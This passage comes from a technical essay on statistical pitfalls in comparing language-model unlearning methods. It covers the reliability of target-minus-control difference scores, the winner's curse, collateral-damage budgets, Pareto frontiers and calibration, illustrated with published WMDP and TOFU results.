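Some difference scores are more reliable than their parts. When Hedge and colleagues counted errors instead of timing responses, the flanker difference in the second group had a reliability of 0.72, against 0.37 and 0.58 for its parts. People rarely make mistakes in the easy condition, so the baseline varied little, and subtracting it removed little of the variation between people. The AI equivalent is a set of removal methods that all do slight collateral damage.

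The low reliability of a difference score also does not justify ranking by T alone. Hedge and colleagues note that fast people are fast in every condition, so dropping the baseline would make the score more reliable, but it would no longer measure distractibility. Similarly, T can reliably measure how hard someone pushed an unlearning method, which is the wrong thing to reward.

### Cronbach and Furby's advice

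Cronbach and Furby's argument about measuring change in people over time also applies to any difference between two variables on a common scale. They showed that conclusions drawn from raw differences are affected by the errors in both measurements. A pupil who has a bad day at the first test will seem to have learned a lot by the second. Selecting the pupils with the largest gains therefore tends to favour those with low first scores, some of whom were just unlucky.

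They derived better estimates of a person's true change by pulling noisy scores towards the group average and using whatever else is known about the person. They then argued that researchers seldom need such estimates and would usually be "better advised to frame their questions in other ways". The alternative depends on the question, and most of their suggestions also apply to capability removal.

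A researcher testing whether two treatments differ should compare the final scores, adjusting for the starting scores if the groups were randomly assigned. For two unlearning methods applied to the same model, this means comparing the methods on their final target scores and on their final control scores, with no need to adjust.

To find out what kind of person gains most, Cronbach and Furby would predict the final score from the first score and personal characteristics together. For attention heads, we would similarly predict T from C and a characteristic of the head, such as its layer. Correlating the layer with T − C answers a similar question but forces C to have the same weight as T.

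Cronbach and Furby objected to that equal weighting more generally. A psychologist might define self-satisfaction as a person's rating of their actual self minus their rating of their ideal self. They saw little reason to think that simple subtraction was the right way to combine the two ratings, and preferred to analyze them as separate variables. The fixed weight in T − C is open to the same objection.

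To pick out unusual individuals, they recommended using a residual, which is a person's final score minus the score predicted from everything known beforehand. For unlearning, one can fit a line that predicts T from C across methods and see which methods lie above it. A positive residual means a method removed more of the target than is normal for the collateral damage it did.

The residual solves the weighting problem, because the weight is estimated from the data, but it is only slightly more reliable than the plain difference. If the two scores have equal variances, reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, the residual has a reliability of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the difference. At a correlation of 0.6, the figures are 0.79 and 0.75. The low Stroop reliabilities of 0.02 to 0.25 included residuals as well as differences. Fitting a line to eight methods would also add estimation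 error.

Reporting T and C separately is good advice because it shows readers what was removed and what else was harmed. But a reader who uses the two pairs of numbers to decide which method is more selective is making the same noisy comparison by eye. Separate reporting keeps a spurious score out of rankings, but it adds no information about which method is better.

### The winner's score is too high

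Unreliable scores do extra damage when researchers use them to choose something. The method with the highest measured T − C probably had some luck, so its true score is likely to be lower. If true scores and errors follow normal distributions, the best guess at a method's true score is

average + reliability × (measured score − average)

If the scores have a reliability of 0.5, the winner's lead over the average should shrink by half when someone measures it again. This is regression toward the mean, which statisticians call the winner's curse when it affects the best of several candidates.

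In the earlier example, T and C each have a standard deviation of 0.10, and their correlation is 0.8. The highest of eight normally distributed scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the following results for a contest between eight methods.

| Method with the highest | Measured lead over the average | Expected true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.014 |
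| T − C | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Choosing by the difference overstates the winner's lead by about three times as much, even though T and C are measured equally well in both rows.

The problem grows with the number of candidates. The best of 1,024 normally distributed scores is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so chance can inflate the top score far more in a search through all of a model's heads than in a comparison of eight methods. Real heads probably do not follow a normal distribution, since a few have very large effects and most have almost none. A head with a very large effect will not lose half of it on a second test. The results for the heads just below it are less trustworthy, because their effects are moderate and many other heads have similar scores.

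Subtracting the worst control adds the downward bias described in the previous section. With five controls and an independent standard error of 0.03 on every test, a head that does nothing will score −0.035 on average, but the best-scoring of 100 such heads will average about +0.05. The formula makes a typical head look harmful to the controls and the top head look selective, even though none of them has any effect. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel in a real search, because the downward bias depends on the number of controls and the upward bias from picking the top head depends on the number of heads.

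Quirke chose heads using this kind of score, so the published selectivities may be somewhat too high or too low. Quirke notes that it is still an open question whether the results hold for a larger set of questions.

The simplest remedy is to choose on one set of data and measure on another. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) looks for heads whose removal improves a model, and it searches on a "discovery set" that shares no questions with the final test. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the same idea to leaderboards by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. Because the second half isn't used in the ranking, its errors don't tend to favour the winner.

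The reported number must come from the held-out data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed research that uses a predictive model to find the best policy and then estimates its benefit. Only two papers (4%) used held-out data to correct that estimate. Another eleven (21%) used held-out data to check the model's predictions but still took the chosen policy's benefit from the original model.

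Splitting the data makes the difference scores less reliable, so the researcher will more often choose the wrong winner. If their reliability is 0.5 on all the questions and the error comes entirely from the choice of questions, it falls to 0.33 on half of them. Writing new questions avoids this, and the researcher needs to test only the winner and perhaps a few close rivals on them. *SOTA or Luck?* also tests a statistical correction that needs no held-out data. The correction draws thousands of smaller samples from the existing tasks to estimate how much choosing a winner inflates the score. In simulations with known true scores, it removed most of the bias.

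With a worst-control score, new questions correct the bias from choosing the head but not the bias from choosing the control, because the largest of five noisy effects is still too large on average. The experimenter can avoid this second bias by identifying the worst control on the first set of questions and measuring the damage to that control on the second. This may miss a control that is really slightly worse, but random error no longer inflates the damage on average.

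Testing on new questions also cannot correct for a lucky training run. If a method scored best because one seed happened to preserve the general skills, that model will do well on any set of questions. To find out whether the method itself produced the result, researchers need to repeat the training with new seeds and average the scores from every run.

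## The case that reliability depends on the comparison being made

Both sides of the debate over difference scores accept the formula for their reliability, but defenders dispute the numbers that critics put into it. Williams and Zimmerman point out that few critics had measured the reliability of real difference scores. Most had calculated it from assumed values, and textbooks printed tables of the results. Zimmerman and Williams had already made this case in 1982. According to Willett's summary in Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, Rogosa and Willett used algebra and a worked example a year later to dispute the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable.

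Two assumptions account for most of the pessimism: that the two measurements vary equally, and that people hardly differ in how much they change.

### Unequal spreads

In the critics' example, with component reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, T − C has a reliability of only 0.5 when T and C both have a standard deviation of 0.10. The variances show why the reliability improves so much if C's standard deviation is 0.03:

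- measured variance of T − C = 0.0100 + 0.0009 − 2(0.8)(0.10)(0.03) = 0.0061
- real variance of T − C = 0.9(0.0100 + 0.0009) − 0.0048 = 0.0050
- reliability = 0.0050 / 0.0061 = 0.82

The real variance has risen from 0.0020 to 0.0050 because C now varies too little to cancel much of the variation in T. The error variance has fallen from 0.0020 to 0.0011. The table repeats the calculation for other spreads.

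| SD of C ÷ SD of T | Reliability of T − C | Correlation of T − C with T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

Equal spreads, which textbooks usually assume, give the lowest reliability when the two components are equally reliable. The score's drift towards a copy of T, visible in the last column, is harmless if the methods really do cause about the same collateral damage, because they then differ mainly in how much they remove.

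Strong unlearning methods may be closer to the opposite case. If they all push accuracy on a four-choice test down to about 25%, T barely varies and most of the differences between methods are in C. With T's standard deviation at 0.3 times C's, the reliability is again 0.82, but T − C is almost a copy of C with the sign reversed. Williams and Zimmerman describe a similar effect in education, where a test that is too easy for pupils after a course bunches their scores near the maximum.

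They also warn against converting both measurements to standard scores before subtracting, because this forces the spreads to be equal. In the example above, standardising would cut the reliability from 0.82 to 0.50. It would also give C 3.3 times as much weight relative to T, so the standardised score measures something different. A researcher who cares that much about collateral damage may want the extra weight, but will have to accept the lower reliability.

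Across Quirke's nine sets of attention heads, the spread of the largest control damage is 0.62 times that of the target damage. The earlier estimates of the selectivities' reliability, 0.80 or 0.39 depending on how well the components are measured, already account for this difference. Assuming equal spreads would lower them only to 0.77 and 0.31. The defenders are right that unequal spreads raise reliability, but the gain here is too small to make a score built from noisy components reliable.

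### Real differences in selectivity

The textbook tables also hold the measured correlation r fixed while the reliability of the components changes. Williams and Zimmerman object that measurement error itself lowers r, so the two cannot move separately. If T and C have equal spreads and the same reliability R, and ρ is the correlation between their true values, then r = Rρ and

reliability of T − C = R(1 − ρ) / (1 − Rρ)

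In their example, ρ is 0.20 and better measurement raises the reliability of the components from 0.30 to 0.75. The reliability of the difference rises from about 0.25 to 0.70, staying about 0.05 lower. When the components' reliability R is 0.9, the reliability of the difference is 0.82 if ρ is 0.5, 0.73 if ρ is 0.7 and 0.47 if ρ is 0.9.

The critics' measured correlation of 0.8 therefore implies a true correlation, ρ, of 0.89. That is believable for methods that differ mainly in strength. But ρ could be much lower for methods that work in different ways and have been tuned to a similar strength, and the same benchmark would then rank them more reliably.

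The extreme version of the pessimistic assumption leaves no real differences. *Critique of Difference Scores*, a page from an online course, describes a model in which a person's true score never changes and each measurement adds fresh noise. Subtracting one measurement from the other cancels the true score and leaves only noise, so the reliability is zero by construction. The equivalent in a removal experiment is an intervention that does only general damage, lowering the target and the control by the same amount. T − C is pure error if every method works like that, but if some methods spare the control more than others, it has real variance, and its reliability depends on the size of that variance.

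Edwards (1994) accepts that reliability has to be tested in each study. But he supports the older warning that difference scores are often unreliable in practice, because their components are often both positively correlated and only modestly reliable. Many removal experiments probably meet these conditions too, since T and C tend to rise together as removal strength increases, and some studies use only a few dozen questions per task.

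### Zero reliability and near-certain detection

Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, made a stranger claim. They argued that a test for differences between treatment groups has the most power when the difference scores have a reliability of zero. (Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect that really exists.)

Suppose eight unlearning methods all have a true T − C of 0.20, and each measured score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.02. There is no real variance between the methods, so the reliability is zero. By chance, the best of the eight will typically score about 0.23 and the worst about 0.17, and a second evaluation will rank them differently. But researchers will still correctly conclude that all eight methods are selective, because a score of only about 0.04 passes the usual 5% test, and an error would have to be eight standard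 errors in the wrong direction to hide the effect.

To see why zero reliability gives the most power, suppose a researcher tests eight methods from a family to find out whether the family is selective on average. The true average is 0.05, and the standard error of each score is still 0.02. The table shows the power of an ordinary t-test, which compares the average of the eight scores with their scatter, assuming the true scores are normally distributed.

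| Real SD between methods | Reliability | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 61% |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 22% |

Real differences between the methods make them easier to rank, but they also make the average less certain, because another eight methods might have given a different average. Overall and Woodward (1976), in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance*, stressed that power falls continuously as such differences raise reliability, and that zero reliability is only the extreme case. Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo (1993), in *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences*, confirmed the paradox with power calculations.

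The table does not apply to a claim about one particular method. Whether that method's selectivity is detectable depends on its own standard error, not on differences between methods.

The pattern also reverses if reliability changes because the error changes. In the table, the error stays the same and only the real differences grow. Zimmerman and Zumbo (2015), in *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power*, calculated both cases for a difference score whose two components have true values that correlate at 0.6. Raising the real variance of each component from 0.2 to 1.8, with the error variance at 1, increased the reliability of the difference from 0.07 to 0.42. Raising the error variance from 0.2 to 1.8, with the real variance at 1, reduced the reliability from 0.67 to 0.18. Power fell in both cases because the total variance of the difference grew. They also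 constructed two sets of scores with reliabilities of 0.096 and 0.904 that give the same power, because the real and error variances are swapped.

Krajcsi's (2026) review of this literature, *Reliability and statistical power*, explains that reliability depends on the ratio of real variance to error variance, while the power of a test on an average depends on their sum. Variances of 2 and 1 have the same ratio as variances of 4 and 2 but a different sum, so the ratio does not determine the sum. Krajcsi concludes that an effect can be both easy to detect and unreliable. It is still unclear whether such effects are usually unreliable, because the studies that found the pattern mostly chose tasks scored by subtraction.

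### Reliability and precision

Much of the confusion comes from using "reliability" to mean precision, or how small the error is in the score's own units. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, imagine six people who all have a true score of 100 and whose measured scores are off by less than a billionth of a point. These measurements are extremely precise, but their reliability is zero because the true scores don't vary. Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, had used a similar case to question whether the traditional idea of reliability is relevant to measuring change.

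Luck Lab's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* uses a thermometer to illustrate the psychologist's definition of reliability. By that definition, the same thermometer would count as more reliable in Chicago, where temperatures vary widely over the year, than in San Diego, where they hardly change.

A leaderboard can have the same problem. If seven methods each have a true T − C of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.02, their reliability is zero because their true scores are identical. Now add an eighth method, with the same standard error, that damages everything equally and so has a true score of zero. The true variance across the eight is 0.0044 and the error variance is 0.0004, which gives a reliability of 0.92. Reliability rises because the eighth method is easy to tell apart from the others, but the order of the other seven is still random. A benchmark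 that includes a few weak baselines can therefore have high reliability without helping readers choose among the methods they might use. Recalculating the reliability among the leading methods would reveal this.

Krajcsi advises researchers who study individual differences to recruit a more varied group, which raises reliability. Similarly, someone studying why some attention heads are more selective than others benefits from including a wider range of heads. Measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of each variable's reliability, so if selectivity truly correlates at 0.6 with a head's layer but has a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation will be about 0.42. Adding more methods does not help someone choosing between two particular ones, because the comparison between those two stays as uncertain as before.

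Reducing the error is useful for every purpose, and the most dependable way to reduce it in Krajcsi's field is to add trials. The equivalent in measuring capability removal is adding questions, or adding training runs if the random seed causes most of the error.

### Objections to the paradox

Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, called the zero-reliability result "statistical legerdemain" and cautioned against making too much of it. They argued that the reliabilities of the two components still affect power directly, and that one can define the reliability of a difference so that power depends on it. Their most serious objection was that the statistical model behind the paradox rarely suits psychological data.

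In *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, Overall largely conceded the first point and said that he and Woodward had never denied it. Zero reliability was an "ad absurdum example" meant to stop researchers from rejecting every difference score on principle. Noise in the measurements before and after a treatment weakens the correlation between them, and subtraction helps only when that correlation is substantial. If the two measurements have equal variances, their correlation must exceed 0.5 for the difference to vary less than the final score alone. In *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions*, Humphreys and Drasgow replied that there was no contradiction to resolve, since a powerful test on a difference score requires reliable measurement.

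Their new definition counts treatment effects as part of the real variance, and Overall was much less willing to accept it. He called it "the ultimate manipulation" because reliability would then depend on which treatments the researcher had picked.

In a comparison of unlearning methods, the methods are both the treatments and the things being scored, whereas a psychology experiment scores the people who receive the treatments. The reliability of an unlearning leaderboard therefore depends on which methods are on it, and it determines the power to detect differences between them. Suppose eight methods have normally distributed true scores and the standard error is known. A test at the 5% level of whether the methods differ at all will detect a difference 43% of the time if the reliability is 0.5, and 98% of the time if it is 0.9. Low reliability therefore weakens a claim that one method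 is better than another, even though, because of the paradox, it need not weaken the claim that the methods are selective.

Humphreys (1993), in *Further comments on reliability and power of significance tests*, blamed the whole controversy on statisticians who vary each quantity independently, which researchers often cannot do. Benchmark designers are similarly limited, because they can reduce the error but cannot change how much the existing methods differ. For a fixed set of methods, anything that raises reliability therefore also raises power.

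### Comparing groups of interventions

The reliability paradox concerns change within one group, such as the slowdown everyone shows when arrows conflict. Comparing patients with healthy people depends on differences between individuals, which noise obscures. Some psychologists have nevertheless taken the paradox to mean that unreliable scores are fine for any comparison between groups. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) quotes several papers that make this mistake.

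Researchers often express such a gap as a standardised difference, d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Error does not bias the gap itself, but it inflates the standard deviation, so

observed d = true d × √reliability

Suppose someone asks whether one family of interventions is more selective than another, and the true d is 0.8. With a reliability of 0.5, the observed d is about 0.57, and the total number of interventions needed for 80% power doubles from about 49 to 98. Few studies have close to that many distinct methods, though a comparison of attention heads in early and late layers could easily include that many heads.

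The loss is greater if noisy scores also define the groups. If a researcher labels heads "selective" or "unselective" by splitting them at the median score, measurement error puts some heads in the wrong group. Karvelis and Diaconescu found in simulations that the observed d is then roughly the true d multiplied by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, that of the score used for the split and that of the score being compared. If both are 0.5, a true d of 0.8 becomes about 0.4.

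Modest unreliability does less harm. NCEE's *Assessing the Reliability of State Assessments* (2009), a guide for US education researchers, gives the example of a trial with 80% power to detect a true d of 0.20. If the outcome test has a reliability of 0.80, its power drops to 71%.

Luck Lab argues that a more varied population raises reliability but lowers the power to detect a difference between groups. This seems to contradict Karvelis and Diaconescu, but the two arguments hold different things constant. Luck Lab keeps the raw gap between groups fixed, so the gap is harder to detect when individuals vary more. Karvelis and Diaconescu keep the true d fixed, so a more varied population also has a larger raw gap. Their assumption is natural when the groups come from splitting a continuous score, since a wider spread pushes the two halves further apart. It is less natural when comparing two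 existing families of unlearning methods, because there is no reason to expect the raw gap to grow with the spread. Under either assumption, more measurement error reduces the observed d and the power, as Karvelis and Diaconescu conclude.

### Choosing between two good methods

Suppose that method A scores 0.24 on T − C and method B scores 0.20, each with an independent standard error of 0.02. A is twelve standard errors above zero and B is ten, so both almost certainly removed more of the target than of the control. The gap is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.028, which gives a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.095. A is probably more selective, but B could be slightly better.

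More data could settle the comparison between the two methods, but the amount needed depends on the true gap. If the error comes entirely from the choice of questions, detecting a true gap of 0.04 with 80% power takes about four times as many questions, and detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about sixteen times as many. The earlier comparisons with shared data suggest that testing both methods on the same questions reduces these numbers.

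The interval may be enough for a decision even without more data, because it puts B's possible disadvantage at less than 0.10. If a gap that small doesn't matter to a developer, they can choose between the methods on cost or on how well the removal survives further training. But a developer who cares about a gap of 0.05 cannot yet choose on selectivity, even though both methods passed the test against zero.

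## The case for comparing target effects at equal collateral damage

T and C both change with the strength of an intervention, so each method has a trade-off curve showing how much of the target it removes at each level of collateral damage. Instead of combining T and C into a contrast score, an evaluator could choose an acceptable level of collateral damage and see which method removes the most of the target at that level.

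### The exchange rate in T − C

The table shows how letting one point of removal offset one point of collateral damage affects a comparison of two hypothetical methods. Method A is more precise, but its effect on the target soon levels off, while the effect of the less precise Method B continues to increase.

| C | T for A | T for B | T − C for A | T − C for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
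| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

If we tune each method to maximise T − C, B scores 0.26 and A scores 0.19. Someone who considers collateral damage three times as important as the target effect would maximise T − 3C instead, and then A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.10. The ranking changes as the weight on C passes two.

Which method scores higher also depends on the operating points that researchers report. A leads by 0.08 if both methods run at C = 0.02, and B leads by 0.10 if both run at C = 0.10. If one paper reports A at C = 0.05 and another reports B at C = 0.02, A looks far better (0.19 against 0.10), but the two scores don't show that B caused less than half as much collateral damage.

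Comparing T at a fixed C requires a collateral budget instead of an exchange rate, and the choice of budget can also determine the winner. Here A wins at a budget of 0.02 and B wins at 0.10. A budget is probably easier to defend than an exchange rate, because a developer can say how many points of general accuracy they are willing to lose, but few could say how many points of hazardous knowledge one point of accuracy is worth.

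None of this matters if one method's curve lies above the other's everywhere. That method is then better at every budget, and also at every exchange rate if we tune both methods for that rate.

### The most removal within a budget

Karvonen and colleagues set a strict limit on collateral damage when they score sparse autoencoders on unlearning. They keep only the questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in every ordering of the answer options, so accuracy starts at 100%. The target test uses WMDP's biology questions, and the control test uses four MMLU subjects unrelated to biology: US history, geography, computer science and human ageing.

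For each autoencoder, they try 16 settings, which combine two limits on how often a feature may fire on ordinary text, two feature counts (10 or 20) and four clamping strengths. They keep only the settings with control accuracy above 0.99 and report the lowest biology accuracy among them, so the budget is C < 0.01. Clamping features requires no further training, so the test takes about 10 minutes per autoencoder.

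Autoencoders from the deepest layers tested in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models consistently scored near zero. Without more information than the score, this could mean either that clamping their features hardly affects biology performance or that it does so only at strengths that exceed the limit on collateral damage.

Other budgets are much looser. In *CALIBURN* (2026), a method passes if it achieves more than 80% of RMU's unlearning while lowering general performance by no more than 15%. A blunt method like B could easily pass that rule and fail the one in SAEBench.

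### Matching the control scores

Researchers can also try to give every method the same collateral effect instead of setting a maximum. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek et al., 2026) compared eight methods on WMDP by choosing a version of each with an MMLU accuracy close to 35%. The unmodified 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% on MMLU and 53.0% on WMDP's biology questions. Guessing scores 25%, so the matched models had lost about half of their measurable general knowledge. The comparison is fair, but it provides little evidence about which method is best when collateral damage must be small.

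The match was also only approximate, with MMLU accuracies from 34.3% to 36.2%. This affects the comparison between ETW, the method that Koh and colleagues propose, and an older method called WGA:

| Method | MMLU accuracy | Biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ETW | 35.2 | 36.5 |
| WGA | 36.2 | 38.7 |

ETW seems to have removed 2.2 points more biology accuracy than WGA, but it also did more collateral damage. WGA removed about 1.6 points of biology accuracy for each point of MMLU accuracy it lost. If it had continued at that rate until it reached ETW's MMLU accuracy, its biology accuracy would have been about 37.1%. That would close about 70% of the gap, and the remaining 0.7 points are well within the error of a 1,000-question test.

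Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, argue that tuning is a poor way to match methods. Small changes in the settings can alter the model a lot, every attempt requires another unlearning run, and even intensive tuning often failed to restore the control performance they wanted. They instead restore it after unlearning, by averaging the parameters of the original and unlearned models:

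mixed model = (1 − α) × original + α × unlearned

Both the forgetting and the collateral damage grow fairly smoothly as α goes from 0 to 1. The procedure, which they call calibration, is then simple:

1. Measure the original model's score on the data it should keep.
2. Find the largest α at which the mixed model still has a chosen share of that score.
3. Compare the mixed models on the data they should have forgotten.

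The score is extraction strength, which is one minus the share of the correct answer a model needs to see before it completes the rest exactly. A model that has memorised the answer scores close to 1.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 after the removal of 10% of the TOFU authors. KL is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a variant of gradient ascent designed to avoid collapse.

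| Model | Retained data | Forget data | Retained data, reworded | Forget data, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.530 | 0.310 |
| Gradient difference | 0.777 | 0.098 | 0.478 | 0.120 |
| KL | 0.777 | 0.279 | 0.473 | 0.124 |
| NPO | 0.777 | 0.370 | 0.510 | 0.124 |

The three methods match almost perfectly on retained data, so gradient difference is clearly ahead on the original wording. On reworded versions of the same data, its lead disappears and NPO retains slightly more, which shows that methods can match on one control measure and differ on another.

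Other comparisons match collateral damage much less closely. On Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, gradient ascent kept 86% of the original retain score, NPO 92% and gradient difference just over 100%. Their forget scores were 0.249, 0.350 and 0.494, so the methods that caused more collateral damage also produced more forgetting. Gradient ascent's apparent lead may only reflect its greater collateral damage.

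Calibration by mixing models can also change which method scores better. Mixing is only one way to weaken an intervention, and a shorter training run might preserve more of the forgetting for the same collateral damage. A method can therefore score worse than another after mixing even if it would have scored better at its own best settings.

*GRU* (2025) applies the calibration at three budgets, which shows part of each curve. GRU modifies existing methods by removing the part of each unlearning step that conflicts with the retain data. The table shows forget quality on Phi-1.5 after unlearning 5% of the authors. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value from a test that compares the model with one never trained on those authors, so values nearer zero are better. The unmodified model scores −28.8.

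| Utility kept | Gradient ascent with GRU | NPO with GRU |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | −8.6 | −9.5 |
| 90% | −15.2 | −12.9 |
| 95% | −18.8 | −14.0 |

The curves seem to cross, as in the invented example, although the gap at 85% is small and has no error bar. NPO is the better base method for anyone who wants to keep at least 90% of the model's utility.

### Pareto frontiers and guardrails

A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. Finding the frontier requires neither an exchange rate nor a budget, but it often leaves several very different methods to choose from.

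Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, measure leakage, the share of test prompts that still draw out something close to the deleted answer. Their collateral measure is perplexity on retained data, which is 1 for perfect prediction and rises as predictions get worse. Four methods were on the frontier for deleting complete TOFU answers from GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model:

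| Method | Leakage | Retain perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99.9% | 1.24 |
| SELU | 92.9% | 1.29 |
| GraphSU | 46.8% | 3.27 |
| GRU | 38.1% | 79.11 |

DPO is on the frontier because it has the lowest perplexity, even though it leaks nearly everything. Khan and colleagues therefore cap perplexity at 10. This excludes GRU and leaves their own method, GraphSU, with the lowest leakage.

The paper describes its limit on collateral damage as a practical choice rather than a universal cutoff, and reports that GraphSU ranks first at any limit from 5 to 50. At a stricter limit of 3, SELU would rank first, with 92.9% leakage.

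This frontier has only one operating point per method. GRU was clearly applied too strongly, with a perplexity of 79, and a weaker setting might have done much better. *GRU* reports calibrated results on a different model, which show that the method can forget a good deal while keeping most of the model's utility.

### Area and product scores

An area score reduces a curve to one number. For each budget, we take the most removal that a method achieved within it, and then average over the budgets. In the invented example, the average for budgets up to 0.10 is 0.195 for A and 0.167 for B. If we extend the range to 0.20 without testing any stronger settings, the averages become 0.23 for A and 0.26 for B, so B now scores higher. The researcher therefore has to choose a range of budgets instead of an exchange rate.

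Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, calculate an area from a single operating point. If W is accuracy on WMDP and M is accuracy on MMLU, their score is

[1 − (W − 0.25) / 0.75] × [(M − 0.25) / 0.75]

The first factor is 1 when the model can only guess on WMDP, and the second is 0 when it can only guess on MMLU. The product is the area of a rectangle with these two factors as its sides.

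An unmodified model already gets a substantial score, because it gets some of the hazardous questions wrong. With W = 0.60 and M = 0.65, it scores 0.53 × 0.53, or 0.28. A model that has lost all its hazardous knowledge and 19 points of MMLU accuracy also scores 0.28. The four unmodified models that Atil and colleagues tested scored between 0.27 and 0.30. On Llama 3.1, RMU scored 0.29, the same as the unmodified model. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether RMU did almost nothing or removed a lot of hazardous knowledge while badly damaging general ability.

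Koh and colleagues use a riskier product in their TOFU experiments. They multiply two measures of failure, the negative logarithm of forget quality and the percentage of utility lost, so lower scores are better. But a zero on either measure makes the whole score zero, regardless of the other. An unmodified model has lost no utility, so it scores zero, which is meant to indicate an excellent result.

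To avoid this, they exclude models whose first measure is above 12. That limit has no effect when the task is to remove 1% of the authors from Llama 2, because the unmodified model starts at 2.9. SCN, a method that targets nouns, also finished at 2.9, with the same privacy leakage as the unmodified model, so it seems to have removed nothing. But its utility had risen slightly, so the product was −0.81, the best of the eight methods. Koh and colleagues point out a similar case in which another method scored well despite failing their forgetting criterion.

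### Estimating the exchange rate by regression

Researchers who have only one published operating point per method can try to estimate the exchange rate from the data. Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, objects that using a difference to predict an outcome forces its two components to have equal and opposite weights. Edwards would enter them separately:

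outcome = a + b₁T + b₂C

The outcome might be the number of training steps needed to restore the removed skill. We can then test whether b₂ = −b₁, as T − C assumes. The difference is a special case of this equation, so it cannot predict anything that the two components together cannot. In one job satisfaction dataset, Edwards found that relaxing the constraints of several kinds of difference score nearly tripled the explained variance on average. Part of any such gain is automatic, because extra coefficients never make the fit worse.

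We can apply the same idea across methods by fitting T = a + bC to their results and ranking them by the residuals described earlier. If the slope b is 1, this gives the same ranking as T − C.

Noise in C makes the estimated slope too shallow. Random errors spread the methods out along the C axis without moving them along the T axis, so the line flattens. If the errors in T and C are independent, then

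expected slope = true slope × reliability of C

Suppose a group of equally selective methods differ only in strength, and the true slope is 2. If C has a reliability of 0.7, the expected slope of the fitted line is 1.4. A method with 0.05 more true collateral damage than average should have a T that is 0.10 higher, but the fitted line predicts an increase of only 0.07. The method's score is therefore 0.03 too high because it is more destructive. Dividing the slope by the reliability of C corrects the bias, provided someone has measured that reliability.

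Eight methods are also too few to estimate a slope well. If T varies twice as much as C and their correlation is 0.8, the slope is 1.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 2.8. That interval includes 1, so these data could not rule out the one-for-one rate that the regression was supposed to replace. A line fitted across methods also does not show how T and C would change if we weakened one method, which we need to know to compare methods at equal C.

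### Noise in the collateral effect

Comparing methods at equal C does not remove the measurement error in C. If the measured C is too low by 0.01, the method is really operating further along its curve than we think, and its T is too high by about 0.01 times the slope of the curve. With independent errors, the variance of the matched target effect is roughly

Var(T) + b² Var(C)

where b is the slope at the budget. For T − C, b is 1. If T and C each have a standard error of 0.02, the difference has a standard error of 0.028, but a matched comparison on a curve with a slope of 1.6 has one of 0.038. Matching is less noisy than subtraction only where the curve is flatter than one for one. The psychometric objection to difference scores therefore applies to matched comparisons too, although matching still answers a more useful question.

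Error in C can also put a setting on the wrong side of a budget by chance. Under a rule like SAEBench's, with a control test of 200 questions, a setting passes if it gets at most one wrong. A setting with a true control accuracy of 0.98 exceeds the budget but passes about 9% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 0.995 is within the budget but fails about 26% of the time. Reporting the best of 16 settings then favours those that were lucky on the target or control test.

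*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) guards against this by choosing settings on one set of questions and testing them unchanged on another. Raj steered seven behaviours up and down in four models, which gives 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the steering strength that changed the behaviour most while lowering accuracy by no more than 1, 3 or 5 points on each of three general benchmarks. A strength qualified only if the lower end of a 95% interval for the change in accuracy was within that limit.

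| Budget | Cases with a usable setting | Passed both tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The average effect on behaviour was nearly the same on the new questions (0.124) as on the first ones (0.125). Most failures at the 1-point budget came from the general benchmarks. Of the 24 settings, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget.

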